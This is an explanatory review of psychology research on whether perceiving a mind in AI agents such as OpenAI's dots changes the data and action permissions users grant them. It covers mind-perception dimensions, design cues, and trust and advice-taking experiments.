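# How seeing a mind in AI agents affects the permissions people give them

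## What does it mean to see a mind in an agent and to give it permission?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on a person's behalf, such as by reading mail, running commands or making purchases. Its user must decide what it may read, spend and change, and what it may do without being asked. The user may also believe that the agent plans and remembers, or even that it feels. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for judging that something has mental capacities, whether or not it does. Testing whether mind perception changes how much access people give an agent requires careful definitions of "mind" and "permission".

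OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, are a current example of such agents. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said users could delegate work to a dot as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A dot has its own computer, works in the apps its user connects and keeps going between conversations. The user chooses what it can do on its own and can pause it at any time, as OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains. OpenAI's December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, shows five fuzzy, brightly coloured characters and lists several errands. In one, the dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

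### Kinds of permission

Suppose a user wants that sort of help, and the dot asks for a mailbox, a calendar and a payment card. A permission is authority to use certain data or take certain actions, and these three requests cover several kinds. Searching the mailbox for a receipt only reads data. Giving a shop the order number and home address shares data, and the user cannot take it back. If the dot moves a dentist's appointment in the calendar, the user can reverse the change in a few seconds, but the user cannot reverse an angry email to the shop or the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

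Permissions also differ in how long they last. A user can approve one purchase or give standing permission, which covers later purchases not yet thought of. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps. "Always ask" requires approval even for reading, while "Allow read actions" requires it only for changes. "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions" are forms of auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking about each action. OpenAI counts an action as riskier when it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, so sharing and irreversible actions mostly count as riskier. The company also limits the broadest permissions by leaving "Allow all actions" out of the account-wide menu and "Always allow" out of some prompts.

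Connecting an account is a separate grant from any of these. Switching a mailbox back to "Always ask" does not disconnect it, and OpenAI warns that the change does not revoke access already granted to the provider's account. With payment cards, the size of the grant also varies. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a wallet feature that completes purchases with the user's approval, and the plan in Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) would let users set spending caps and restrict an agent to certain merchants. Asking only whether the user gave the agent access to the card is therefore too coarse, because a card with a $50 cap and an approval prompt is a very different grant from a card without either.

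### The 2007 survey

People also perceive different kinds of mind, and the standard account of these kinds predates all of these products. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, grown men and women, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and a robot called Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, such as which was more capable of feeling pain, using a five-point scale. Eighteen of the questions concerned mental capacities, and six concerned personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more.

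Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity, then calculated how the capacities correlate across characters. Fear and hunger, for example, correlate strongly if the characters that score high on fear also score high on hunger. Principal components analysis reduces such correlations to a few underlying dimensions, and here two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variance. The researchers then used varimax rotation, which turns the dimensions so that each capacity lines up with one of them as closely as possible. The resulting dimensions are experience and agency. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. Agency, the perceived capacity to think and act, includes seven capacities, among them self-control, morality, memory and planning. Some later work uses other names. For example,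 *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* (Takahashi, Ban and Asada, 2016) calls the corresponding dimensions emotion and intelligence.

Some mental capacities don't fit neatly under either experience or agency. Gray and colleagues' *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) lists the loadings, which measure how strongly each capacity is tied to each dimension. Hunger loads 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control shows nearly the reverse. But thought and consciousness load about equally on both dimensions, thought at 0.68 on experience and 0.73 on agency, and consciousness at 0.71 and 0.69. Thought is probably the capacity that people most readily see in a fluent agent.

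*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kismet was seen as having moderate agency, between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old, and about as much experience as the dead woman. The wording may have raised Kismet's standing a little, because Gray and colleagues used mental language, telling respondents that it "perceives" social signals and delivers "his own signals" back. When Ladak and colleagues had 975 Americans rate 26 entities, all 14 AI systems fell between inanimate objects and an ant on agency, and participants rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. A robot's position depends a good deal on which other entities are included and what the researchers ask, so these results don't show that perceived agency has collapsed since 2007. The newer study covered different systems, and its participants gave ratings from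 0 to 100 on two agency questions (making plans and exercising self-control) instead of comparing characters in pairs.

The distinction between agency and experience is useful because the two go with different moral judgements. Across the 13 characters, Gray and colleagues found that deserving punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and only 0.26 with agency. Permission may follow agency, since people want a capable helper, but this is only a guess because the survey had no question about trust or about what respondents would let any of the characters do.

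### One dimension, two or three

Several groups of psychologists dispute the count. In the 2007 study, respondents compared many characters on one capacity. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, think this method shows how people rank beings, though it is usually taken to show which capacities people think belong together. They instead had each participant judge a single character, at first a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. In all four of their studies, the capacities fell into three groups: body (hunger, pain, tiredness), heart (embarrassment, pride, guilt, telling right from wrong) and mind (remembering, seeing, communicating, working toward a goal). When they used the 2007 procedure, they reproduced the 2007 result, which suggests that both findings are sound and describe different things.

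Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also finds three dimensions, but his division matters more for permissions. He objects that the agency factor mixes planning and self-control with memory, morality and emotion recognition. When he used a larger set of capacities, agency split in two. One part, which he calls moral and mental regulation, covers having values, deliberating and choosing. The other, reality interaction, covers perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. A user could easily credit a dot with the second set and not the first, and a single agency score would hide the difference. That user would have reason to let the dot search the mailbox but no particular reason to let it decide what to send.

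*Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) argues instead for a single scale running from no mind to a highly developed one. Participants rated every entity on every capacity, and across four studies one component explained 80% to 85% of the variance. The samples were small groups of psychology students, and the studies used no more than 11 capacities between them.

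The data are more similar to the 2007 data than the apparently contradictory conclusions suggest. Before rotation, the larger component in 2007 explained 88% of the variance and the smaller one 8%. After rotation, each dimension explained about 48%, calculated by adding the squared loadings in the supplement. So the 2007 data also contained one very large "more mind or less mind" component, which rotation divided between two axes. Some of this must come from the choice of entities, since any list that runs from a rock or a dead person to a healthy adult will produce a large general scale. Someone deciding about one particular agent is using only a narrow range of that scale, where the smaller differences could matter more.

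Researchers still usually measure perceived mind as agency and experience, and some evidence suggests that it is useful to separate the two for AI. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) asked people about AI minds before a 15-minute chat with an AI companion. Belief in AI agency predicted whether people thought the companion could inspire or improve them, while belief in AI experience predicted whether they thought they could feel in sync with it. The traits grouped under agency vary more. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* found both dimensions in a factor analysis of robot ratings, but morality fell under experience rather than agency.

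### Anthropomorphism, social habit, autonomy and perceived agency

Writers on AI often conflate four things that can occur separately. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that isn't human. It doesn't require mind perception, because people anthropomorphize a dot when they give it a gender or a face, even if they don't think it plans anything. Mind perception doesn't require anthropomorphism either, since people see minds in dogs without thinking of them as human.

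Research on "computers are social actors" holds that people automatically apply social scripts to computers, for example by being polite to them. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, distinguish this from anthropomorphism because they consider anthropomorphism an intentional attribution and the social response an unconscious one. A person can thank a computer and, if asked, deny that there is anyone to thank. Banks and Li review evidence that people's behaviour towards a machine can differ from their stated beliefs about its mind. This is a problem for studies that measure mind perception with a questionnaire alone. A user might click "Allow" because refusing a friendly request feels rude, and no question about the agent's capacities would detect that.

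Actual autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing it. It depends on both the software and its settings, so the same dot is more autonomous under "Allow all actions" than under "Always ask". Perceived agency is the user's judgement, and it can change while the system stays the same. Pauketat and colleagues showed something close to this in four experiments with 2,702 participants, who read descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient raised its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience. Autonomy in this sense, the capacity to govern oneself, is not quite the same as agency. Still, the result suggests that people could see an agent with a warm, emotional manner as better able to act independently, even though its manner doesn't change what it can do.

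### Trust, reliance, delegation and permission

The words for what people do with agents need the same treatment.

| | What it is | How to measure it | Example with a dot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | The belief that an agent will do what one needs | Ratings on a questionnaire | The user agrees that the dot would handle a refund properly |
| Reliance | Acting on an agent's output or letting it act | Behaviour, such as how often people follow its output, including when it is wrong | The user accepts the dot's summary of the price-match policy without opening the page |
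| Delegation | Handing over a task or decision before seeing what the agent will do | Choices between doing a task oneself and handing it over | The user tells the dot to sort out the internet bill |
| Permission | Authority to use certain data or take certain actions, once or from then on | Settings, approvals and refusals, ideally from logs of real use | The user connects the mailbox and picks "Allow low-risk actions" |

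Trusting an agent's competence and giving it access often go together, but in ordinary situations they sometimes don't. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love to have an agent do his administrative work. But he won't give any commercial agent his email or banking details, because someone could take advantage of it or it could go beyond his instructions. Neither worry is about whether the agent can do the paperwork. A questionnaire that asked only about competence might record high trust from a person who grants no access.

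People can also give permission without much trust. Some apps accept only a full set of permissions, and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users who see the message "All permissions are required" to reconnect and approve every one the app needs. A user who wants the calendar feature badly enough will do so, whatever they think of the agent. In a managed workplace, the employer's policy may decide the permissions before the worker sees a prompt. Delegating a task is different from giving permission, too. A user can ask a dot to draft a reply without authorizing it to send anything, or give it standing permission to read the calendar without assigning it a task.

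A standing permission also puts more at stake than a typical reliance experiment, in which a participant accepts or rejects one piece of advice and a mistake means one wrong answer. The permission covers every later action of that type, including the rare one that empties an account. People could be sensible about single pieces of advice and careless about standing permissions, or the reverse, so findings about advice are useful but indirect evidence about how people grant access.

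### The chain from design to permission

With these terms in place, the idea that seeing a mind in an agent leads people to give it more access becomes a chain:

design cue → perceived mind → trust → permission

A design cue is any feature that might suggest a mind, including the agent's persona (the name, voice, manner and character it presents). Each of the three links in the chain needs its own evidence. A study showing that a human voice raises perceived agency supports only the link from cue to perceived mind. A study of real permission settings may show what users allow but not what they think of the agent.

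Correlations from separate studies of each link can't simply be combined to show how perceived mind relates to permission. If perceived mind correlates at 0.5 with trust, and trust correlates at 0.5 with permission, the correlation between perceived mind and permission could be anything from −0.5 to 1. Even in the best case, where every link is causal and linear and perceived mind affects permission only through this chain, the effects multiply, so three standardised effects of 0.3 produce a total effect of only 0.027.

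Even the most favorable case is doubtful. A cue could affect permission through social habit, without making people see a mind in the agent. Seeing a mind could also lead people to give an agent less access. In the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, describing an AI as autonomous made AI seem more threatening. Giving permission might even lead people to see more of a mind, since a user who turns on auto-approval will see the agent do more by itself and may conclude that it has more of a mind.

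The cleanest test would assign the cue at random, then measure perceived mind, trust and the permissions people actually give, all in the same people. This would show whether the cue changes permission. It would give weaker evidence about whether the cue works through perceived mind and trust, because the experimenter assigns only the cue, and people who see more mind in the same agent may differ in other ways that also make them more willing to grant access.

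## What makes people see a mind in an AI agent?

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a widely used theory of why people anthropomorphize, or see human qualities in nonhuman things, in some situations and not in others. The theory has three factors. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit (elicited agent knowledge). The other two are motives, the wish to understand and predict what something will do (effectance motivation) and the wish for company (sociality motivation). The theory covers anthropomorphism in general, but the human qualities in question include intentions and emotions, so most of it also applies to mind perception.

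### What the theory predicts for an agent

People know more about being human than about being anything else, and they use that knowledge when something reminds them of a person. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research. Surface features should therefore matter a good deal. An agent shown as a dot with a name and a chatty voice should seem to have more of a mind than the same software behind a plain text box. The difference should be smaller for people who have other knowledge to use, such as an engineer who knows how the agent picks its next step.

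People look for intentions when they need to predict what something will do and have no simpler way to do it. An agent that moves a dentist's appointment without explanation gives its user more reason to wonder what it is planning than one that files receipts the same way every evening. Surprising behaviour should therefore make an agent seem to have more of a mind, and higher stakes probably do too. For example, an agent that can spend money might seem to have more of a mind than the same agent limited to weather forecasts.

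A single feature can both reduce and increase how much mind people see in an agent. A log of every step makes the agent more predictable, which should reduce perceived mind. But if the designers write the log in the first person, with remarks like "I'm not sure about this one", it also makes the agent seem more human, which should increase perceived mind.

The wish for company depends more on the user than on the agent, so a lonely person should see more of a mind in the same agent than someone who has just come home to their family, even if both use identical settings.

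Some evidence suggests that the two motives direct attention to different kinds of mind. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) asked Americans to imagine working for a government agency that deals with an enemy country. Some had to predict the country's next move, and others had to befriend it. In one experiment, 224 people divided $100 million between task forces studying the country's capacity for agency and task forces studying its capacity for experience. Those who had to predict gave $65.6 million to the study of agency, and those who had to befriend gave $59.5 million. Both groups favored agency, and the motive shifted the split by only about $6 million.

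If this carries over to AI, a user who gives an agent access to a bank account will mostly wonder what it plans to do, and a user who wants company will wonder somewhat more about what it feels. But the evidence concerns rival countries, so applying it to AI is a large extrapolation. Participants also chose what they wanted to find out, rather than judging how much of a mind was there.

### What people notice and what they agree to

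The theory leaves open which features of a conversation bring human knowledge to mind. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this question with 1,100 people in ten countries. Each participant chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics. Afterwards, participants rated it on 5-point scales and described in their own words what had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human.

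In the written answers, 32.1% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24.4% how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 22.5% its response speed. The researchers counted favourable and unfavourable mentions together, so people judged chatbots by these features, but the features didn't always make a chatbot seem more human. Hardly anyone mentioned the traits psychologists usually ask about, though most people agreed with statements about them on the rating scales.

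| Trait | Rated the chatbot 4 or 5 out of 5 | Mentioned the trait in written answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | Under 0.5% |

Part of this gap comes from what the questions asked. People explaining why a chatbot felt human will name things they could observe, and they can't observe consciousness. They probably wouldn't mention it when explaining why a colleague seems human either. So its absence from the written answers doesn't show that participants thought the chatbot lacked consciousness.

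The 75% is also hard to interpret. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that naming a trait on a scale may lead people to endorse it. "Conscious" is also vague enough that a participant could have meant only that the chatbot kept track of the conversation. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, by contrast, people rated ChatGPT about the same as a rock for pleasure and pain. The samples and scales were different, but the two results are unlikely to reflect one settled belief about whether chatbots have minds.

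The coding of the written answers was rough. Two human coders agreed only weakly (their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.28), and the AI model that coded the full set had an average F1, an accuracy score, of 0.53 out of 1 against their labels. The order of the top three features could easily be wrong, but the coding errors would have to be much larger for consciousness to have been a common answer that the coding missed.

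A percentage from a mind perception scale is a poor estimate of how many users are thinking of the agent as having a mind when they click "Allow". Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, because any inflation from the scale's wording should affect the groups about equally. In comparisons between countries, the wording may inflate ratings more in one country than in another. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's humanlikeness at 3.98 on average, against 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of that difference may be real, and some may come from translation or from how people in each country use rating scales.

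In a second study by the same group, people saw a chatbot with a more humanlike design and manner as more humanlike, but no more conscious or intelligent.

### What people hear about a system beforehand

Many people form a view of AI agents from advertisements and news stories before they use one. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested how much such messages matter. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computer science to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long and had the same introduction, narrator and style of graphics. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described suitable tasks, and the third presented them as potential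 companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, each on a 7-point scale.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning rose from 4.47 to 5.00, and ratings of emotional ones rose from 1.62 to 2.15. Ratings of bodily capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale. The overall effect persisted when the researchers dropped the five capacities the video had mentioned, which suggests that viewers were not simply repeating it. The machine and tool videos did not lower people's ratings of mental capacities, which suggests that plain technical language may do little to reduce how much mind people already see.

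The companion video raised perceived mind, but people who saw it trusted the outputs of language models less (4.31) than people who saw the tool video (4.77). Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people and added a test of reliance, in which participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. The companion video again raised perceived mind, but its viewers agreed with Theta about as often as everyone else did, roughly three times in four. The only difference was that people who had seen the machine video were less willing to accept self-contradictory answers.

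Seeing the model's answers also reduced the effect. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated cognitive capacities after working with Theta gave an average of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them before. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half were inconsistent, so the mistakes may have lowered the ratings. An agent that works well might not lower them.

The companion video suggested thoughts and feelings together, so it can't show whether suggesting one makes people assume the other. Pauketat and colleagues separated the two in four experiments on autonomy and sentience. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, searches for information and writes summaries. In the autonomous version, Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind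 instead. In the sentient version, it feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content for a long time. In matching descriptions, Corion lacked these abilities. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

The first experiment varied only Corion's autonomy, and describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points on a 100-point scale (1.30 standard deviations). The second varied only its sentience, and describing it as sentient raised its perceived autonomy by about 37 points (1.64 standard deviations). Both effects are very large.

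In the third and fourth experiments, every participant read about both capacities. Describing Corion as sentient still raised its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience, but the effects shrank to roughly 0.4 and 0.25 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistics). They probably shrank because participants in the earlier experiments who read that Corion had feelings, and nothing about its independence, assumed a good deal of independence too. Participants had much less to assume when the description stated outright that Corion could not act by itself.

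Most users of a real agent are probably closer to the first situation, because they know little about how independently it can act and have to infer this from what they see. But a fuzzy character on a screen suggests feeling far less strongly than a statement that the assistant feels intense pleasure, so a real persona probably changes perceived autonomy by much less than 37 points.

People saw autonomous AI as more threatening in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but the effect was small, at about half a point on a 7-point scale in the first experiment and only about 0.1 standard deviations in the fourth and largest experiment. Sentience made AI seem more harmful only in the second experiment, where participants knew nothing about Corion's autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues think sentience may worry people mainly when they assume it comes with autonomy.

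A persona that hints at feelings might therefore raise perceived autonomy without causing the alarm that an open claim of independence would. The experiments don't test this directly. Their questions about harm concerned robots and AI in general, including harm to future generations, and a person can worry about that and still be willing to let an assistant sort their mail.

### Differences between types of system

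How much mind people see also depends on the type of system. Ladak and colleagues had each participant rate 13 of their 26 entities, each shown with a picture and a two-sentence description. The AI systems' agency scores ranged from 21.9 out of 100 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39.4 for Cicero, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero's score was about the same as a toddler's. Experience scores for the AI systems ranged from 4.9 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.9 for Jennie.

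AgentGPT, a program that breaks a goal into smaller tasks and carries them out, was the closest match to today's agents. People rated it somewhat higher than ChatGPT on agency and about the same as a rock on experience. They rated Replika, a companion chatbot, about the same as ChatGPT on agency but somewhat higher on experience. Programs seem to gain perceived agency by doing tasks and perceived experience by offering company.

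The descriptions may have produced some of this. Participants read that AgentGPT "can achieve complex goals" and then rated how far it could make plans and work towards goals, so a high score partly reflects the description. ChatGPT's description mentioned conversation and answering questions. Dots combine broad freedom to carry out a user's errands with an endearing character, which none of the 14 systems did. Such an agent might not simply score like AgentGPT on agency and like Replika on experience. If hints of feeling raise perceived autonomy, as they did for Corion, it could score higher than AgentGPT on agency.

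People also don't necessarily see more of a mind in AI systems as the systems become more capable. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the average rating of the ten cognitive capacities covered by both surveys fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025. The researchers suggest this happened because people were becoming more familiar with the technology. But they had also switched from screening participants for knowledge of AI to screening them for use of language models, which could account for some of the drop.

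### Watching an agent work

People can often watch an agent at work, which gives them cues that a turn-by-turn chatbot doesn't. Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, studied two such cues with a text editor in which an AI model suggested changes to an essay. One version made suggestions only when the writer pressed a button. A second made them while the writer was typing. The third also worked in real time and had a visible cursor that moved through the text, highlighted phrases and typed out suggestions one character at a time. Forty-eight people wrote a short opinion piece in one version and then tried the other two on shorter tasks.

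In interviews, participants generally said that real-time suggestions felt more human than suggestions on request, and that the cursor also felt more human. Several compared it to sharing a Google Docs file with another person, which fits the idea that an agent's resemblance to a person brings to mind what people know about humans. The cursor also made people wonder what the agent was doing. One writer stopped mid-sentence to see what would happen next, and another said it was almost as if the agent were thinking. A wish to predict the agent would produce these reactions. But people also found the cursor distracting, and some felt watched. At least one participant stopped noticing it after the initial surprise.

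This research was exploratory and relied mainly on interviews, and "more human" is a less specific judgement than a rating of agency or experience. No version combined the cursor with suggestions on request, so it isn't clear whether a cursor would have the same effect when the agent isn't working alongside the writer.

Timing alone may affect whether people see a mind in an agent. Earlier studies reviewed by Yin and colleagues suggest that instant replies make chatbots seem less human, which may be one reason so many people in the ten-country survey mentioned speed. An agent that spends ten minutes on a task might seem to be thinking, even if it is only waiting for a web page to load.

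The cursor's movements in the text editor were staged. The researchers had watched eight colleagues edit a document and programmed the cursor to imitate them, moving from sentence to sentence, jumping back and fidgeting. The model received the whole text at once. Participants nevertheless said that the cursor helped them see where the AI was checking, and one used it to decide which section was safe to keep writing in. Users can supervise an agent's clicks by watching a cursor that marks where they really happen, but a staged cursor can make users feel equally well informed without showing which files the agent has read.

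## Does seeing a mind make people trust an agent's work more?

An early driving-simulator study supported the idea that seeing a mind in an agent makes people trust its work more. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) randomly assigned 100 people to drive one of three simulated cars. The first was an ordinary car. The second could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter followed a script that explained its features, suggested when to use them and described what was about to happen. The third drove itself in the same way but had a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice, which delivered much the same script.

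After a six-minute course, participants rated their car from 0 to 10 on how smart it was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was coming and plan a route. The average rating was 2.6 for the ordinary car, 5.9 for the nameless self-driving car and 7.3 for Iris. Participants also answered eight questions about trust, such as how safe they would feel if they owned the car and how willing they were to give up control to it. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash the researchers had made practically unavoidable. The researchers treated a smaller rise in heart rate and a milder startle as signs of trust.

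Iris scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the nameless self-driving car on the average of all ten trust measures. The difference in stated trust was small enough to be chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in heart rate and startle was clear, at 0.68 standard deviations.

Staying calm in a crash is only an indirect sign of trust, since a soothing voice could also calm people. Watching the road less would be a more direct sign of reliance. The researchers filmed the drivers, who looked away from the simulator less than 3% of the time in both self-driving cars. So there is no sign that Iris made people less watchful, although a difference would be hard to detect when people look away so little.

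After the crash, participants judged how responsible the car, its designers and its manufacturer were, and how much punishment they deserved. They blamed Iris 0.44 standard deviations less than the nameless self-driving car, and blamed both more than the ordinary car. Waytz and colleagues reason that a competent driver looks less at fault when someone else hits them. The other vehicle clearly caused this crash, so the result may not hold for accidents the agent causes.

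### What the name and voice brought with them

The experiment changed the car's name, gender and voice together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The voice was also used for a job that a live experimenter did in the other self-driving car, so people with Iris heard more from the car and less from a person in the room.

A bigger problem is that the scale for perceived mind overlaps with driving skill. Being smart, anticipating events and planning a route make up most of good driving. Even the question about feeling was about the car's surroundings, which is closer to sensing than to pain or pleasure. Participants might have thought Iris was a better driver without thinking it had much of an inner life.

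Waytz and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a cue could affect trust through a measured belief, and found that perceived mind could account for the effect. But they coded the ordinary car as 0, the nameless self-driving car as 1 and Iris as 2. The analysis therefore includes the large difference between a car that can't drive itself and one that can, which would raise ratings of both mind and trust whatever the car was called.

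Later work suggests that the voice may have contributed a lot to this effect. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model. It either only wrote its answers or also spoke them, and it called itself either "I" or "the system". Adding speech made people anthropomorphize the model more and rate its information as more accurate. The word "I" raised rated accuracy and lowered perceived risk in only one context. In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley found that simple humanlike cues did not make an automated agent seem human or improve trust in it. This is weak evidence about whether perceived mind affects trust, because the cues did not change perceived mind.

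### Perceived intelligence, perceived feeling and advice

Believing that an AI is smart might affect trust differently from believing that it has feelings. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) measured the two beliefs separately and looked at what people did as well as what they said.

In their experiment, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each one, they saw advice and could change their answer. The researchers said the advice came from ChatGPT, but they had taken it from people who did the quiz earlier. The advice was therefore about as accurate (62%) as the participants' own answers (63%). It contradicted the participant's first answer on 39% of questions, and participants switched on 58% of those.

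Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on twenty capacities, either before or after the quiz. Ten were capacities for intelligence, the researchers' name for agency, such as memory, planning and reasoning. The other ten were capacities for experience, such as fear, pleasure and hope. People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence took more of the advice, while people who rated it higher on experience took less.

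| Capacities | Average rating | Standard deviation | B | Standard error of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 59.4 | 25.0 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Experience | 12.3 | 19.1 | −1.04 | 0.51 |

B is the difference in advice-taking, in percentage points, associated with a one-point difference in rating. In the table, B is three times as large for perceived experience as for perceived intelligence, but the ratings had different spreads, so multiplying each B by the standard deviation of its ratings gives a fairer comparison. Ratings of intelligence varied widely, while most people rated experience near the bottom of the scale, so one point covers a larger share of the usual differences between people on experience.

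Even that isn't enough here, because the statistical model also included an interaction, which lets the effect of one rating depend on the other. Each B then describes people whose other rating is zero, unless the researchers first shifted the ratings so that zero means average. The large standard error for experience suggests that they didn't. If so, −1.04 applies to somebody who thinks ChatGPT has no intelligence, a view far from the average participant's.

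The published interaction of 0.01 allows a rough correction. For someone with an average view of ChatGPT's intelligence, the B for experience is about −0.45, though rounding means it could be anywhere from −0.15 to −0.74. For someone with an average view of its experience, the B for intelligence is about 0.43. Rating ChatGPT's intelligence one standard deviation higher then goes with about 11 percentage points more advice-taking, and rating its experience one standard deviation higher goes with 8 or 9 points less. An exploratory analysis of each separate choice also gave coefficients of nearly equal size, 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience. The two links are therefore probably similar in strength, but the one for experience is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval in the main analysis (−2.04 to −0.04) only just excluded zero.

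Colombatto and colleagues measured these beliefs rather than manipulating them, so the results are correlations. Someone who already finds ChatGPT useful may both call it intelligent and follow its advice. Advice-taking also varied with habits, with frequent users of digital assistants taking more advice and frequent users of social AI such as Replika taking less. Following the advice could also lead people to think more highly of ChatGPT, but average ratings were about the same before and after the quiz, which is evidence against a large effect.

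People who happened to get more accurate advice were no more willing to follow it (r = 0.06), and switching left overall accuracy at 63%. Participants had no easy way to check the advice, so this doesn't suggest they were foolish. In this setting, people's beliefs about the system's intelligence predicted how much they relied on it, but its actual accuracy did not.

Participants also rated how far ChatGPT has conscious experiences, and 43% chose the lowest rating. These ratings had a slight negative correlation with advice-taking (r = −0.10). The data were inconclusive about whether there was a real negative correlation or none, but they were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. This is strong evidence against the worry that people who think an AI is conscious will follow its advice more. Consciousness ratings rose with both the intelligence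 and the experience participants attributed to ChatGPT. Those two were linked to advice-taking in opposite directions, which may have cancelled out.

### A trust game in six countries

The second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues avoids the problem of correlation by assigning humanlike cues at random. Its 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, chatted with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Each version combined a humanlike or machine-like design with high or low sociability. The humanlike design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and replies of varying speed and length, while the machine-like design had a robot emoji and quick, neutral replies. The more sociable versions were warm and empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions, while the less sociable ones were factual and focused on the task.

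Afterwards, participants played a trust game for real money. Each person got 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the person sent, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. Someone who sent all 100 points would end up with 150 if the chatbot returned half of the 300, and with nothing if it kept everything.

Giving the chatbot both a humanlike design and a sociable manner raised its "humanlike" rating by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and either feature alone raised it by about 0.2. But the amount of money people sent differed by only 0.002 standard deviations between the most and least humanlike versions. With about 600 people per version, the researchers could rule out differences as large as 0.2 standard deviations, and the data were 12 to 35 times more likely if the amounts sent didn't differ between versions than if they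 did. Stated trust didn't rise overall either.

The cues were strong enough to affect behavior, as people sent more messages to the most humanlike version, by 0.25 standard deviations. But the cues did not change how competent people thought the chatbot was, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this is why trust stayed the same.

The game is limited evidence about trust in an agent's work because it measures whether people expect the chatbot to share money. A user could doubt that and still trust it to compare phone tariffs. The researchers also told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximize its own points, and a friendly manner may not have outweighed that. The questionnaire is more relevant because it covered whether the chatbot's information was correct. All four versions ran on the same fluent model and discussed everyday topics, so the experiment shows what extra human-likeness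 adds to a system that already converses well, but not the effect of fluency itself.

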